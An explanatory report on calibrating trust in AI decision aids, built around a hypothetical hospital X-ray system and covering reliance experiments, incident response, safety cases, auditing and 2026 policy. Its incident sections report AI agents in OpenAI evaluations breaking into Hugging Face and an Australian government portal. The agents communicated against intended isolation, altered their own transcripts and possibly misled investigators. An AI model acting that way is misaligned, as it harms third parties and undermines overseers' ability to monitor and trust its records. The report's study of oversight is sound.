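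Accuracy seems to influence trust more than explanations do when experimenters vary both. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, Papenmeier and colleagues (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, with explanations that were more or less faithful to the model. A more accurate classifier always received more trust than a less accurate one, whatever their explanations were like. Participants also rated the inaccurate classifiers as less predictable, although reversing the answers of the classifier that was wrong 97% of the time would have given the right answer 97% of the time.

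Nearly all of these participants were members of the public doing small tasks online, but bad advice can mislead specialists too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to read, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers coped better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

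Findings from experiments with language models are mostly consistent with those of Bansal and colleagues. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. People relied on its answers more when it gave an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The same year, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that people overestimated how likely a language model's answers were to be right, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how sure the model was.

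Sources and contradictions probably help because the user can check them. If that is right, the X-ray system should mark the edge of the suspected collapse so that a radiologist can check it herself. A general heat map gives her much less to check. When the system misses a collapse, it has nothing to mark, so explanations are unlikely to help with these errors, which are the most dangerous.

### Four ways to show the record

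The hospital can show staff how reliable the system is in several ways. For the X-ray system they might look like this, with some more invented numbers:

| Display | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|
| Overall figure | "Catches 9 in 10 collapsed lungs. About 1 flag in 4 is right." |
| Confidence for each case | "Strong flag. 7 out of 12 flags like this are right." |
| Known weak spots | "Misses 1 in 3 collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain." |
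| Live performance | "Last 30 days: caught 267 of 300, within the expected range." |

An overall accuracy figure is the easiest to provide. It clearly affected trust in the speed-dating experiments, but *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), another experiment on fake reviews, found that showing the model's accuracy together with guidelines for spotting fakes did not significantly raise trust. The larger weakness is that an overall figure is the same for every image, so it can set the general level of a radiologist's trust but can't help her decide which flags to doubt.

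Showing a confidence figure for each case can help users decide which cases to check first. Suppose 12 of the day's flags are high-confidence and 7 of them are right, while the other 21 or 22 are low-confidence and only 2 are right. A radiologist with five minutes to spare can then start with the 12 high-confidence images. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, participants who saw only the AI's recommendation and a confidence figure did better than both the AI alone and people working alone.

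But the confidence shown to users has to match the model's true error rate. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their classifier's raw confidence before showing it because the match was poor. The hospital would have to check the match on its own patients. In a 2020 experiment on predicting people's incomes, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that showing confidence improved the calibration of trust but not the final decisions, perhaps because participants had too little knowledge that the model lacked. A table in Bansal and colleagues' paper lists the accuracy in that experiment as 73% for people with the model's help and 75% for the model alone. Rechkemmer and Yin showed people several indicators together in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022), and found that the model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected their willingness to follow it more than its confidence did.

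Some evidence comes from aviation, a more dangerous setting. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested pilots in a simulator with an aid that advised them how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence level as it changed stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and they were more likely to reverse a wrong decision.

A confidence score can't expose mistakes that the model makes confidently, such as a low score for a collapsed lung without a drain. To catch those, staff need to know where the model is weak. In 2023 Ángel Alexander Cabrera and colleagues had 225 people classify reviews, satellite images and birds with help from an AI, and showed some of them short descriptions of how the AI performed on particular kinds of cases. These descriptions could improve joint accuracy, because people caught more of the AI's failures and relied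 on it more where it was strong. The evidence is thinner than for confidence scores, but the method suits the X-ray system well, because a radiologist can see at a glance whether a patient has a drain. The list of weak spots should be short, because staff are unlikely to remember 15 warnings. They may also assume that everything not on the list is safe.

Of the four, only a live display can show that something has changed. Yin and colleagues' feedback screen is the best evidence that people use such information. They also describe a study by Kun Yu and colleagues in which participants used a quality monitor in a simulated factory and received feedback on its results. Participants' trust settled at a level that matched the monitor's accuracy, though failures affected their trust more than successes did.

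People may react to noise if the display shows a daily figure. On an ordinary day, chance alone can make the number of correct flags anything from 4 to 14, so the figure would vary between roughly 12% and 42%. Over a month, with about 1,000 flags, it would stay within about 3 percentage points of 27%. The display should therefore cover a month and include the range that the hospital would expect by chance, leaving sudden faults to the monitoring alarm.

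For the X-ray system, it seems best to show the strong or weak label on each flag, the warning about drains beside unflagged images, and the monthly figures on a page that staff can open. None of the experiments tested this combination, so the hospital would have to test whether it works.

### Measuring whether people rely on the system at the right times

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, and the two can diverge after an error. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies. In the only one that deliberately introduced AI errors and measured behaviour, people's reliance fell less than their trust ratings did. A radiologist, for example, may complain about a system and still accept nearly everything it shows her. None of the six studies formally analysed calibration.

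The most useful measurement compares how often people follow the system when it is right with how often they follow it when it is wrong. Simple agreement is misleading because a radiologist who agrees with the system might have reached the same answer without it. The speed-dating experiments avoided this problem by asking for a first answer before showing the model's. A hospital can do the same in a training session, where each radiologist reads old images with known answers, gives a first answer, sees the system's result and then gives a final answer.

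Only the cases where the radiologist and the system disagree are informative. Suppose three radiologists each disagree with the system on 100 images about whether the image shows a collapsed lung. There are only two possible answers, so either the radiologist or the system must be right each time. For each radiologist, the system is right on 60 images and the radiologist on 40.

| Radiologist | Follows the system when it is right | Follows it when it is wrong | Difference | Correct final answers |
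|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 of 60 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 10 points | 54 + 8 = 62 |
| B | 45 of 60 (75%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 60 points | 45 + 34 = 79 |
| C | 15 of 60 (25%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 5 points | 15 + 32 = 47 |

The table shows that A and C have nearly the same problem, because neither can tell when the system is wrong. A questionnaire would probably show only that A trusts the system and C doesn't. Always following the system would give 60 correct answers, so A's own judgement adds only two. B follows it about half the time and does far better than A or C.

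*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two causes of loss: relying too much or too little overall, and relying in the wrong cases. We can apply a rough version of this split to the table. A followed the system 86 times and made 38 errors. Someone who followed it equally often but chose the cases perfectly would have made 26. So 12 of A's errors come from choosing the wrong cases and the other 26 from following too often. Of C's 53 errors, 16 come from choosing the wrong cases and 37 from following too rarely. Instead of perfect choice, the framework itself uses a fairer standard, based on what a rational person could have achieved with the information the user had.

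The hospital can use the same table to test a new display. Suppose an explanation makes B follow the system 10 percentage points more often, whether the system is right or wrong. B then follows it in 51 of the 60 cases where it is right and 10 of the 40 where it is wrong, and the number of correct answers rises from 79 to 81. B would trust the system more but make almost as many errors, which is roughly what Bansal and colleagues found. A good display would widen the difference in the fourth column.

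For the X-ray system, the hospital should keep false flags and misses in separate tables. A radiologist who follows a false flag may order an unnecessary scan, but one who accepts a miss may leave a collapsed lung untreated. A combined score could hide the second problem if performance on the first is good.

The samples are also small. If B wrongly follows the system in 6 of 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 30%. The hospital can combine results from several radiologists to judge a display, but it shouldn't rank individuals on 40 images each.

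To collect enough errors in a training session, the hospital also has to use a set of cases in which the system is wrong unusually often, and staff who notice this will be more careful than they are at work. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. People are therefore likely to check least when a system has done well for months, a condition that a one-hour test won't reproduce.

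Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices them. A hospital could similarly add a few old images in which the AI system missed something to the day's reading list, and tell the radiologist that an image was a test as soon as they have reported it. The hospital would have to keep these reports out of real patients' records. Each test also takes time away from patients, so one or two a week per radiologist may be the limit.

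Software can also estimate the mismatch as people work. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot on a language model for questions about hiring, finance and law. It estimates the user's trust, mainly from whether they accept its answers, and subtracts an estimate of how much trust the system deserves. If the gap is too large, the chatbot shows a warning and changes its next reply. The gap narrowed in all six cases where users trusted it too much and received a correction. This was a first test with only 15 sessions and no comparison group, and the estimate of how much trust the system deserves depends partly on an observer's judgement. Ding and colleagues also found that their system started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the specific task. A hospital makes the same mistake if it tells radiologists only "90%".

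After an update, the hospital should repeat at least the training-session test, because B's good judgement about when to doubt the old version may not apply to the new one.

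## Responding to a failure and accounting for it

Suppose the hypothetical X-ray system's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, and nobody notices for 30 days because the link that feeds confirmed diagnoses to the monitoring alarm has broken. The hospital sees ten collapsed lungs a day, so about 300 in that time. A working system would have missed about 30 of them, and this one missed about 60. The hospital now has to stop the harm, find those 60 patients, explain what happened, and decide when staff can use the system again.

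### The steps and their order

| Step | For the X-ray system | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Radiologists read unflagged chest X-rays within two hours | No patient waits longer because the system missed something |
| Preserve | Copy the model file, settings and logs, and stop automatic deletion | The hashes of the copies match the originals |
| Reconstruct | Find the day sensitivity fell and what changed then | Rerunning old images reproduces the misses |
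| Find those affected | Reread the images most likely to hide a missed lung | Each of these images has a correct report |
| Disclose | Tell patients, staff, the developer and the authorities | Each has the facts in writing |
| Correct | Repair the cause | The same images now give the right results |
| Resume | The head of radiology checks the new results against the original claim | A named person has approved the restart |

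The first two steps can conflict, because the quickest way to contain a fault is often to reinstall something. A technician who restores last month's software on the morning of the alarm may stop the misses but destroy the only evidence of what caused them. Copying the files first takes minutes, so it's worth doing unless somebody is in immediate danger.

The hospital shouldn't wait for the reconstruction to finish before disclosing the failure. In a first notice, it can state what it knows, what it doesn't know yet and when it will write again.

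### Finding the patients

The system read about 15,000 images in the 30 days and left about 14,025 unflagged. The 60 missed lungs are among these, roughly one in every 234. At two minutes an image, a radiologist would need about 470 hours to reread all the unflagged images.

A good log can shorten the search. It might show that one scanner, which takes a fifth of the images, received new cropping software on the first of the 30 days, and that results from the other scanners still look normal.

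| | Collapsed lungs | Caught | Missed | Unflagged images | Time to reread them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected scanner | 60 | 24 | 36 | 2,829 | 94 hours |
| Other scanners | 240 | 216 | 24 | 11,196 | 373 hours |
| All | 300 | 240 | 60 | 14,025 | 468 hours |

The hospital can find 36 of the 60 patients by rereading a fifth of the images. Those 36 include all the extra patients missed because of the fault. The other 24 are the misses one would expect from those scanners in any month.

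For this to work, the log has to record the archive number, scanner, software versions, threshold and result for every image. The archive number also has to lead to a name and a telephone number.

The log should also record what the radiologist found and when. Many of the 60 patients will have received the right diagnosis a few hours late, but others may have gone home undiagnosed because the radiologist also missed the collapse. The hospital should contact those patients first.

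### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit her. According to Cruise, the car misclassified the collision as a side impact and then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) describes a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Cruise had this video, but many of the people who needed the information didn't get it from the company.

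The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated for Cruise and GM. It found that Cruise had intended to play the whole video at each meeting with regulators, but that connection problems sometimes prevented it, according to Fortune (2024). Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because the company wanted to let the "video speak for itself". Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some employees knew about the dragging but didn't tell the colleagues who had to brief officials the next day. Those colleagues learned of it while watching the video with the officials. Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video and never corrected the impression this left, because its leaders were preoccupied with making clear that a human driver had hit the woman first.

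California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave a harsher account, which the software engineer Dan Luu includes in his condensed version of the law firm's report. The department claimed that the video Cruise played ended before the dragging, and that Cruise had not disclosed that the car moved again after the first impact. It suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October.

SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the state's Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permit. Cruise then stopped its robotaxis across the United States, and WardsAuto's *Cruise 'Misled' Frisco Robo-Taxi Accident Investigators* reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. The chief executive resigned that November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the Public Utilities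 Commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and a criminal fine of $500,000. Losing permission to operate was a more serious penalty than these fines, which were trivial for a company of that size. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had seen did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement over the criminal fine, in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Even if Cruise did not intend to mislead regulators, the video did not increase their trust, because they could not rely on Cruise to tell them what it showed. If Cruise had told them in one written sentence on the first day that the car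 had dragged the woman about 20 feet, the connection problems would not have mattered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an internal evaluation. This was not a safety-critical deployment, but the incident is useful here because the investigators had far more records than they could read, and they explained what they could and couldn't learn from those records.

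The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert. OpenAI takes the affected service offline and preserves its storage |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
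| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The first alert came two weeks before the break-in, so a lack of monitoring can't fully explain what happened. The responders on 27 June had already connected the alert with messages that agents were leaving for one another. But OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about this message board, or grasp its significance, when they dealt with the second alert. As at Cruise, the information was in the company but hadn't reached the people who had to act on it. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

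The restart on 7 July also shows the danger of resuming too early. OpenAI had dealt with the fault it knew about, but agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and found out that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

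### What the outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning and a copy of the message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

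The investigators established the scale of the attack with some confidence. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Some joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

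The limits are at least as instructive for anyone designing a log:

- The transcripts lacked times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct them, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of what agents did on the message board between 7 and 13 July.
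- Agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts in places. All the alterations that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones.
- OpenAI told them that a switch to a fresh copy of the affected service on 6 July had wiped the earlier messages. (OpenAI reports preserving the old storage the day before, so some may survive.)

The investigators also had too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an action had been malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that the model had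 deliberately misled them.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI had responded well. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though Wijk and colleagues state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their editing decisions.

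A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called these terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. METR also wants more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it thinks a full investigation should try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies address the cause, which could take weeks or months. Outsiders have so far checked much of what the agents did, but the explanation of why OpenAI failed to stop them comes mostly from OpenAI.

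### Eighty-four days in Australia

Another OpenAI agent, also in an internal test, gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November show where the response took time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives most of the dates, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the day the breach was discovered.

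| Date (2026) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers it in a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Signals Directorate | 89 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 93 |
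| 24 September | The government announces it | 98 |

(In Canberra the access took place early on 19 June, so by local time the delay before the email was 83 days.)

Discovering the access took the longest. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it only when searching billions of evaluation and training runs for misbehaviour, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the inquiry would also examine why the government's systems had not detected it.

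The next 30 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*) and others that it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts". It could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. It eventually wrote to a public mailbox for reports of security weaknesses, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. Government staff then took another eight days to pass it to the prime minister's office.

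OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The agent did see some non-public material, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. The public can't check much of this, because the government has not released the findings of its rapid review.

The Australian government has released the review's 18 recommendations, and on 10 November it accepted them all. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third as asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is weaker than a promise to introduce it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and significant penalties, with legislation due in 2027. For now, companies decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends'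 *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, although OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

### The EU's deadlines

Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

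The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There are also outer limits, which run from the day that the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
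| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would prevent a technician from reinstalling everything before then.

The X-ray system would mostly fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which covers injuries, because Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights for medical devices. The regulation sets similar reporting deadlines of 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 for a serious threat to public health. It already applies, whereas the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed.

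The clock starts only when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that monitors poorly can meet every deadline in the table while its patients wait for months. Article 73 would not have covered the agent in Australia, which was part of an internal test. But if a 15-day limit had applied, notice would have come after 69 days instead of 84, and OpenAI would still have taken 54 days to discover the incident.

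### Regaining trust after an error

Once the hospital has repaired the X-ray system, it will want radiologists to use it again, but many will have lost trust in it after hearing about the 60 missed lungs. Researchers have tested explanations, apologies and demonstrated improvement as ways to restore trust, though seldom all three in one experiment.

Explaining a failure can raise users' trust too much. In 2003 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, participants distrusted even a reliable one, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. Those who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, including when that trust was unwarranted. If the hospital tells radiologists that new cropping software caused the misses, their trust may therefore recover even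 if nobody has fixed the software.

Whether an apology restores trust can depend on details that have little to do with the error, such as its timing and how human the system seems. Paul Robinette and colleagues found in 2015 that a robot guide in a simulated evacuation could regain people's trust by apologising or promising to do better when it next asked them to follow it, but not by doing so straight after the mistake. In a 2021 experiment with investment advice, Taenyun Kim and Hayeon Song found that a human-like adviser regained more trust by blaming itself, while a machine-like one did better by blaming something else. Neither result is a reason for a hospital to make its software apologise.

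In 2023, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert compared four ways a robot can respond to its own mistakes. Their 240 participants worked with a virtual robot that made three mistakes and, after each one, apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to improve. None of the four responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy after the third mistake.

There is better evidence for showing users that a system has improved. In 2021 Benedikt Berger and colleagues found that people relied less on an algorithm than on a human adviser after seeing both make errors, but that the difference disappeared when the adviser visibly improved. Honeycutt and colleagues found no such effect in their feedback experiments, perhaps because participants had to notice the improvement for themselves.

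Most of these experiments were short and had low stakes, and several measured trust with ratings instead of checking whether people relied on the system at the right times. They also dealt with honest errors rather than deception. In 2006 Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues had people play a repeated game for money with a partner who let them down. Trust recovered after a run of good behaviour, and a promise to change sped this up. But if the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and consistently good behaviour. The partners were presented as people, so the study is a better guide to trust between Cruise and its regulators than to a radiologist's trust in software.

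For the X-ray system, it seems best to start with a demonstration. The hospital can run the repaired version on the 60 X-rays of collapsed lungs from the affected scanner and show radiologists how many it catches. The faulty version caught 24, and the repaired version should catch about 54 if it is back to 90%. The developer must not have used those 60 images to make the repair, or the result will look better than it should. An explanation of the cause can go with the result, and any apology should come from the hospital.

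Even then, the demonstration covers only the known fault. The affected scanner images only about two collapsed lungs a day, so the hospital will need 75 days to support its original claim for that scanner. Until then, radiologists have good reason to trust the system less on images from that scanner than on images from the others, and the hospital should tell them so.

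## Convincing people who cannot check for themselves

The hospital can show its radiologists how many collapsed lungs the repaired X-ray system catches, but patients don't see these results, just as train passengers don't see signalling logs. Patients and passengers have to trust whoever checks the system, and that person needs a way to explain why it is safe.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In 1992 Britain made operators of offshore oil and gas platforms write safety cases, after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

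In a safety case, the hospital explains how its test results, monitoring and logs add up to a claim about patients. A very short one for the hypothetical X-ray system might support this claim:

> The hospital can safely use version 4.2 to decide which adult chest X-rays from scanners P and Q a radiologist reads first.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system flags at least 85% of collapsed lungs | Test on 280 confirmed cases | It catches only 66% of those without a chest drain |
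| 2. The hospital will notice if that changes | Alarm based on confirmed diagnoses, plus a small blind audit | The link that supplies the diagnoses can break |
| **3. Radiologists find the lungs that the system misses (weakest link)** | Reading times in the log; old missed cases added to the reading list | Radiologists may stop looking closely at unflagged images |
| 4. After a failure, the hospital can find the cause and the patients | Complete log; a practice search | Staff may have changed since the last practice |

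The third step, in which radiologists catch what the system misses, is the weakest because so many diagnoses depend on it. The system misses about one collapsed lung a day. If radiologists overlook 5% of those, about 18 patients a year go home undiagnosed, but if they overlook half, about 180 do. The second step then fails too, because the alarm counts only the misses that radiologists find. Raising the system's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would only halve these numbers, so the hospital should first spend any additional money on checking how carefully radiologists read unflagged images.

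The hospital can test its radiologists by showing them old cases that were missed. If they find 30 in a row, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that they overlook no more than about one in ten such cases. With ten radiologists each reading one or two test images a week, this takes two or three weeks. The hospital has to repeat the test from time to time because attention can lapse.

People who write safety cases usually want them to succeed. A Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the task largely as paperwork. An outsider should therefore read the column of doubts first and be suspicious if it is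 empty.

### Who should do the monitoring

Someone has to supply the evidence for each step, and nobody is well placed to supply all of it.

| Who | Access | Skill | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its training data, but patients' results only if hospitals share them | Knows the model best | Bad results cost sales |
| Hospital | Patients, diagnoses and logs, but seldom the inside of the model | Strong in medicine, often weak in statistics | Wants to avoid harm, but has paid for the system and likes the time it saves |
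| Regulator | Can demand records and compare hospitals | Broad, but with few staff per product | Doesn't depend on sales, but may be slow to admit that it approved a bad product |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the contract or the law allows | Varies widely | Wants the client to hire it again |

The hospital should do the daily monitoring, since it learns the diagnoses first. A regulator can see whether the same fault appears in several hospitals. An auditor is most useful for checking what the hospital would prefer not to know, such as how often its radiologists overlook a collapsed lung.

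How auditors are chosen and paid strongly affects how accurate their reports are. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Where they continued to do so, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements found that 59% did. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. AI developers who choose and pay their own auditors create the same conflict of interest, although AI systems are harder to measure than chimney emissions.

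Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends professional standards for people who assess AI, regular tests of their competence, public registers, and bodies that investigate complaints and publish the outcome of disciplinary cases. These measures would help a hospital choose an auditor, but they would do less to reduce the pressure on auditors to please their clients. The Gujarat method seems the better remedy for that.

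### Outside checks in late 2026

EU law already requires an independent "notified body" to assess most medical diagnostic software before its maker can sell it. The newer American commitments mostly concern general-purpose models, which a hospital might use to summarise patients' notes, for example.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the one-page accord is voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it commits the companies to four layers of controls and audits. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks it again, and a board committee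 oversees the process.

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The audited companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will have a large say in what the auditors look for. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her question is a good one, even though her company sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules for auditors.

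Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Someone who works inside a company for months should see much more than METR's investigators could in six days at OpenAI, but may also find it harder to criticise people they work with every day. The value of the pledges will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to see, whether they can publish without permission, and who can dismiss them.

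The US government does some checking of its own. An executive order in June asked developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework for these reviews was confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish it. Until people can read what reviewers look for, knowing that a model was reviewed won't tell them much.

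There is less binding law, though Illinois has an auditing law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a subtitle on independent verification. Crowell & Moring also describe a new federal "Super Intelligence Force", which should report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027.

### What people say would earn their trust

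Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed the public in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which paid for part of the work. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, Gillespie and colleagues collected answers from 48,340 people. They assigned each person at random to questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. People then said whether they would be more willing to trust the system under various conditions:

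| "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…" | Agree |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| **Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability** | **84%** |
| Organisations train staff to use it safely and responsibly | 84% |
| People can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern its use | 84% |
| It follows international AI standards | 83% |
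| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party assures it | 74% |

(The wording here is slightly shortened.) Monitoring is popular, but so is nearly everything else on the list. Seven of the eight figures lie within four points of each other, which suggests that many people were just agreeing that safeguards are good. The figures also include people who agreed only "somewhat". They are good evidence that few people object to monitoring or clear accountability, but they don't reliably show that monitoring matters more.

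Independent assurance came last, but it did much better in focus groups that the British government commissioned. For Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), researchers held two sessions each with 35 people. Participants cared at least as much about who did the checking as about how, and they didn't trust developers to judge their own products. Perhaps the phrase "independent third party" means little to people until someone explains the alternative.

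These participants didn't always need to know how a system had been checked in order to trust it, and knowing didn't always convince them. They were happy to unlock a phone with their face without knowing anything about how the system had been tested. With self-driving cars, safety testing didn't reassure everyone, and many reasonably wanted to see other people use the cars first, though the first users can't have that reassurance.

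The focus groups also reacted to particular terms, sometimes differently from engineers. "Safety testing" and "validation" reassured people. "Performance testing" reassured them less because they thought it served the company. "Formal verification" sounded like jargon, although engineers use it to mean mathematical proof, which is often the strongest evidence available. Participants liked certificates as a shortcut if an independent, expert body issued them. A hospital would do better to tell patients who checked the X-ray system than to explain its sensitivity on a poster.

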